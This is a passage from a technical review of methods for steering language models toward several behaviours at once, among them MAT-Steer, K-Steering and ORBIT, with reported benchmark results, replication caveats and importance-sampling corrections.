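
The program then replaces the amounts $z_1, \dots, z_k$ with target values and leaves $r$ unchanged. The paper calls this orthogonalization because each behavior gets its own coordinate. After the program converts the result back, the change is still a sum of the original vectors, but their strengths now depend on the current activation and on all the targets together. This avoids pushing an activation that is already at the targets, and the order of the behaviors doesn't matter.

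Most of the tests combined two traits in Llama 2 7B. For closely related pairs, changing the strength of one trait disturbed the other about half as much as with plain addition (0.83 versus 1.51 on the paper's measure). The range over which a trait could be steered roughly doubled, but for one nearly perpendicular pair, plain addition gave one of the traits a larger range.

The method reduces interference but does not remove it. In one example, the goal was to make a model less sycophantic while keeping it warm. The unsteered model scored 85% for sycophancy and 61.5% for warmth. Adding both vectors lowered sycophancy to 51.5%, but warmth fell to 30%. With the new method, sycophancy was again 51.5% and warmth was 43%, still well below the unsteered model's 61.5%.

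### Gates that decide where to steer

Adding the same vector at every token also changes text that was fine already. MAT-Steer, by Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, trains a gate for each behavior. The gate reads a token's activation and outputs a number $G_j(h)$ between 0 and 1, which sets the strength:

$$h' = h + G_1(h)\,v_1 + \dots + G_k(h)\,v_k.$$

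Training moves the activations of bad examples toward those of good ones. It penalizes gates that open on good examples, gates that open too often on bad ones, and steering vectors that are not perpendicular to each other. The method then rescales each activation to its original length.

The gates learned to be selective. The toxicity gate averaged 0.61 on toxic text and 0.08 on neutral text, while the other gates averaged 0.14 on toxic text. With Llama 3.1 8B, steering for three qualities at once raised accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on a truthfulness test, from 48.1% to 57.6% on a toxicity test and from 51.8% to 60.3% on a bias test. On the truthfulness test, the penalty for steering good examples mattered more than the penalty for non-perpendicular vectors. Removing the first lowered accuracy to 57.4%, while removing the second lowered it to 59.7%.

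Nguyen and colleagues also steered up to five qualities of written answers, including helpfulness and coherence. MAT-Steer's advantage over other methods generally grew as they steered more qualities. They counted an answer as better if its average score was higher, even if it scored lower on one quality.

Later tests of MAT-Steer were less favorable. Ghasemi and colleagues found that it barely changed the target traits in their benchmark and reduced helpfulness and coherence in another test. Ogasawara and colleagues could not fully reproduce the original setup. Their unsteered model, a closely related version of Llama, already scored 89% on the toxicity test, compared with 48.1% in the original paper, so the size of the gain depends heavily on how researchers run the test.

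*Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024) sets the steering strength without training a gate. It compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without strong steering, and steers strongly only where the two differ. If the text so far already fits the desired behavior, the strength falls close to zero. In tests that combined a choice of language with informality or unsafe content, this method gave the best overall fluency and still steered strongly. However, it requires extra predictions from the model at every token, so it loses much of steering's computational efficiency.

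### Following a classifier's gradient

K-Steering (Oozeer and colleagues) replaces separate steering vectors with one small neural network that scores an activation for every behavior. At each step, the program finds the small change to the activation that would most raise the scores of wanted behaviors and lower those of unwanted ones, then moves the activation in that direction. The direction depends on the current activation, so the method does not assume that the behaviors' effects simply add up. Adding a behavior requires only one more output, but the developer has to retrain the network.

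The main tests of K-Steering covered one to three behaviors in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. A separate classifier measured the change in the final layer. For OLMo 2 7B, K-Steering raised the average probability of the target tones by 0.37 with one target, 0.21 with two and 0.09 with three. Averaging ordinary steering vectors raised it by 0.11, 0.13 and 0.04, respectively.

Much of that decline comes from how the gain is measured. The classifier's probabilities add up to one across six tones, so the largest possible average gain is 0.83 for one target, 0.33 for two and 0.17 for three. A model judge also compared the two methods on the cases where their classifier scores differed most. Its choice of the better method matched the classifier's in eight of ten cases with one or two targets, but in only two of five with three.

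K-Steering did not lower accuracy on a sample of general-knowledge questions. When both methods acted on every layer, neither was clearly better.

### One rotation for all behaviors

ORBIT changes the direction of an activation but keeps its length, which prevents the change from growing as it passes through many layers. Before generation, the program finds the subspace that contains the directions for all $k$ behaviors. Then, for each new token:

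1. It measures how far the activation already leans toward each behavior.
2. It ignores behaviors that the activation already leans toward and weights the others by how far it leans away from them.
3. It combines the directions of those behaviors, using these weights, into one target direction $t$ of length 1.
4. It splits the activation into a part $h_{\text{in}}$ inside the subspace and a remainder $h_\perp$, and turns the first part to point along $t$:

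$$h' = \lVert h_{\text{in}} \rVert\, t + h_\perp.$$

An optional extra push strengthens behaviors that the rotation barely affects. The program repeats these steps at two places in every layer. For 20 behaviors, the steps would make up less than 1% of the arithmetic in an 8-billion-parameter model.

The main tests combined at most three behaviors. The table shows the results for three, averaged over all combinations drawn from five tones or from five personality traits (deception, evil, humor, empathy and sycophancy). Each cell gives a judge's average score for the target behaviors out of 10, then coherence out of 100.

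| Targets and model | Unsteered | Added vectors | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tones, Llama 3.2 3B | 5.22, 91 | 5.49, 86 | 4.96, 84 | 5.79, 88 |
| Tones, Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.21, 91 | 5.62, 85 | 5.24, 91 | 5.59, 84 |
| Tones, Llama 3.1 8B | 5.16, 90 | 5.74, 87 | 4.88, 88 | 5.65, 88 |
| Traits, Llama 3.2 3B | 1.92, 93 | 2.33, 86 | 1.92, 85 | 3.75, 90 |
| Traits, Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.79, 94 | 1.84, 86 | 1.82, 94 | 3.18, 89 |
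| Traits, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.86, 93 | 2.21, 89 | 1.85, 89 | 3.83, 88 |

ORBIT was clearly better on traits, which the other methods hardly changed. On tones, adding vectors with tuned strengths did slightly better than ORBIT on two of the three models. ORBIT lowered coherence by 2 to 7 points.

The averages also hide failures on individual behaviors. With three tones, an average answer improved on only 39–48% of its targets, depending on the model, compared with 58–72% for three traits. The paper's text gives lower figures than its table for some settings, including 57% instead of 81% for two traits on Llama 3.2 3B. With three tones on Llama 3.2 3B, the score for the tone that responded worst fell by about one point.

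Ghasemi and colleagues also tested steering toward four and five tones at once on Llama 3.1 8B. ORBIT scored 5.16 and 4.90 respectively, higher than the other steering methods, but the paper gives no unsteered scores for comparison. Unsteered scores from smaller sets can't be used instead, because the judge's ratings depend on how many tones it rates at once. The unsteered model's average rose from 3.86 with one target tone to 5.16 with three, although both averages covered the same five tones. It is therefore unclear whether steering toward four or five tones improved the answers.

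ORBIT can suppress a behavior by reversing the behavior's steering direction, which is closer to what many rules require. When ORBIT steered Llama 3.2 3B to be more casual and less like an expert, the casual score rose from 1.5 to 8.2 and the expert score fell from 7.3 to 1.4. Coherence fell by about 10 points.

### Why steered outputs do not follow the target distribution

Sampling from the target distribution requires weighting each token by the probability that the finished answer will be valid if that token is chosen, but constructing a steering vector does not involve measuring that probability.

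In the earlier example of three binary digits that must include a 0, suppose steering raises the probability of a 0 from 0.5 to 0.7 at every position. The pass rate rises from 87.5% to 97.3%. The target makes 000 and 011 equally likely, but their probabilities are now 0.343 and 0.063, because steering keeps raising the probability of a 0 even after the output contains one. Even after a filter removes 111, the total variation distance from the target is 0.23, more than twice the distance for masking.

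More accurate merging of the vectors would not fix this. *First-Order Steering* (2026) defines a target distribution over the next token for a combination of behaviors. It measures how much each behavior, steered alone, changes the logarithm of every token's probability, adds the changes, and rescales the result into a probability distribution. It then uses gradient descent to search for a merged intervention that reproduces this distribution. Even a perfect match would combine the behaviors one token at a time. The GPT-2 test with the physicist and author prompts showed that this can favor very different text from combining the probabilities of whole answers.

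### Using a steered model as a proposal

Steering can still supply drafts that are more likely to pass. If $q(y)$ is the probability of a draft under the steered model and $p(y)$ its probability under the base model, a program could work as follows:

1. Generate several drafts with the steered model and record $q(y)$ for each.
2. Check every rule and discard the drafts that fail.
3. Run the base model once over each remaining draft to compute $p(y)$.
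4. Return one of these drafts at random, with probability proportional to $p(y)/q(y)$.

Particle methods use the same kind of weights, and the output approaches the target distribution as the number of drafts grows. The extra model pass is faster than writing a draft because the base model can process all the tokens in parallel. The steered model must be able to produce every valid answer. Steering alone preserves this property, but common sampling settings that exclude unlikely tokens do not.

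Suppose steering raises each pass rate in the mild case of the running task from 0.90 to 0.98. The joint pass rate then rises from 0.12 to 0.67, and the expected number of drafts per valid answer falls from 8.2 to 1.5. The studies above do not show that steering can improve 20 behaviors at once by this much.

The saving also depends on what else steering changes. If steering only makes violations rarer, all valid drafts have the same weight and the correction does not reduce the effective sample size. Suppose instead that each block has two valid wordings that are equally common without steering, and steering makes one of them appear 60% of the time. Over 20 blocks, the uncorrected valid answers are at a total variation distance of 0.34 from the target, and after weighting, 100 valid drafts have an effective sample size of only about 44. If steering makes one wording appear 80% of the time,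 an effective sample size of one takes about 7,500 valid drafts.

Exact sampling is harder because the program would have to accept each valid draft with a probability proportional to its weight. Even with the 60% shift, this would take about 130 steered drafts per answer, compared with 8.2 when redrawing from the base model. Steering is therefore more promising when an approximate match is enough, or when the base model passes so rarely that redrawing is impractical.

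*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a steered model as the proposal distribution to estimate how often the original model produces rare bad outputs. Steering makes these outputs more common, and importance sampling corrects the estimated rate for this increase. For sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, this method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size tested. Stronger steering produced more of the rare outputs but could widen the mismatch with the original model. These results do not show how well the method would choose a single answer that obeys 20 rules, because an estimated rate averages over many outputs.

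Prompting can improve the proposal without access to the model's activations, so steering is worth adding only if it raises pass rates further. Tests by Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it can. Adding MAT-Steer to prompts with worked examples raised accuracy from 55.3% to 62.7% on truthfulness, from 51.3% to 58.3% on toxicity and from 56.5% to 63.5% on bias.
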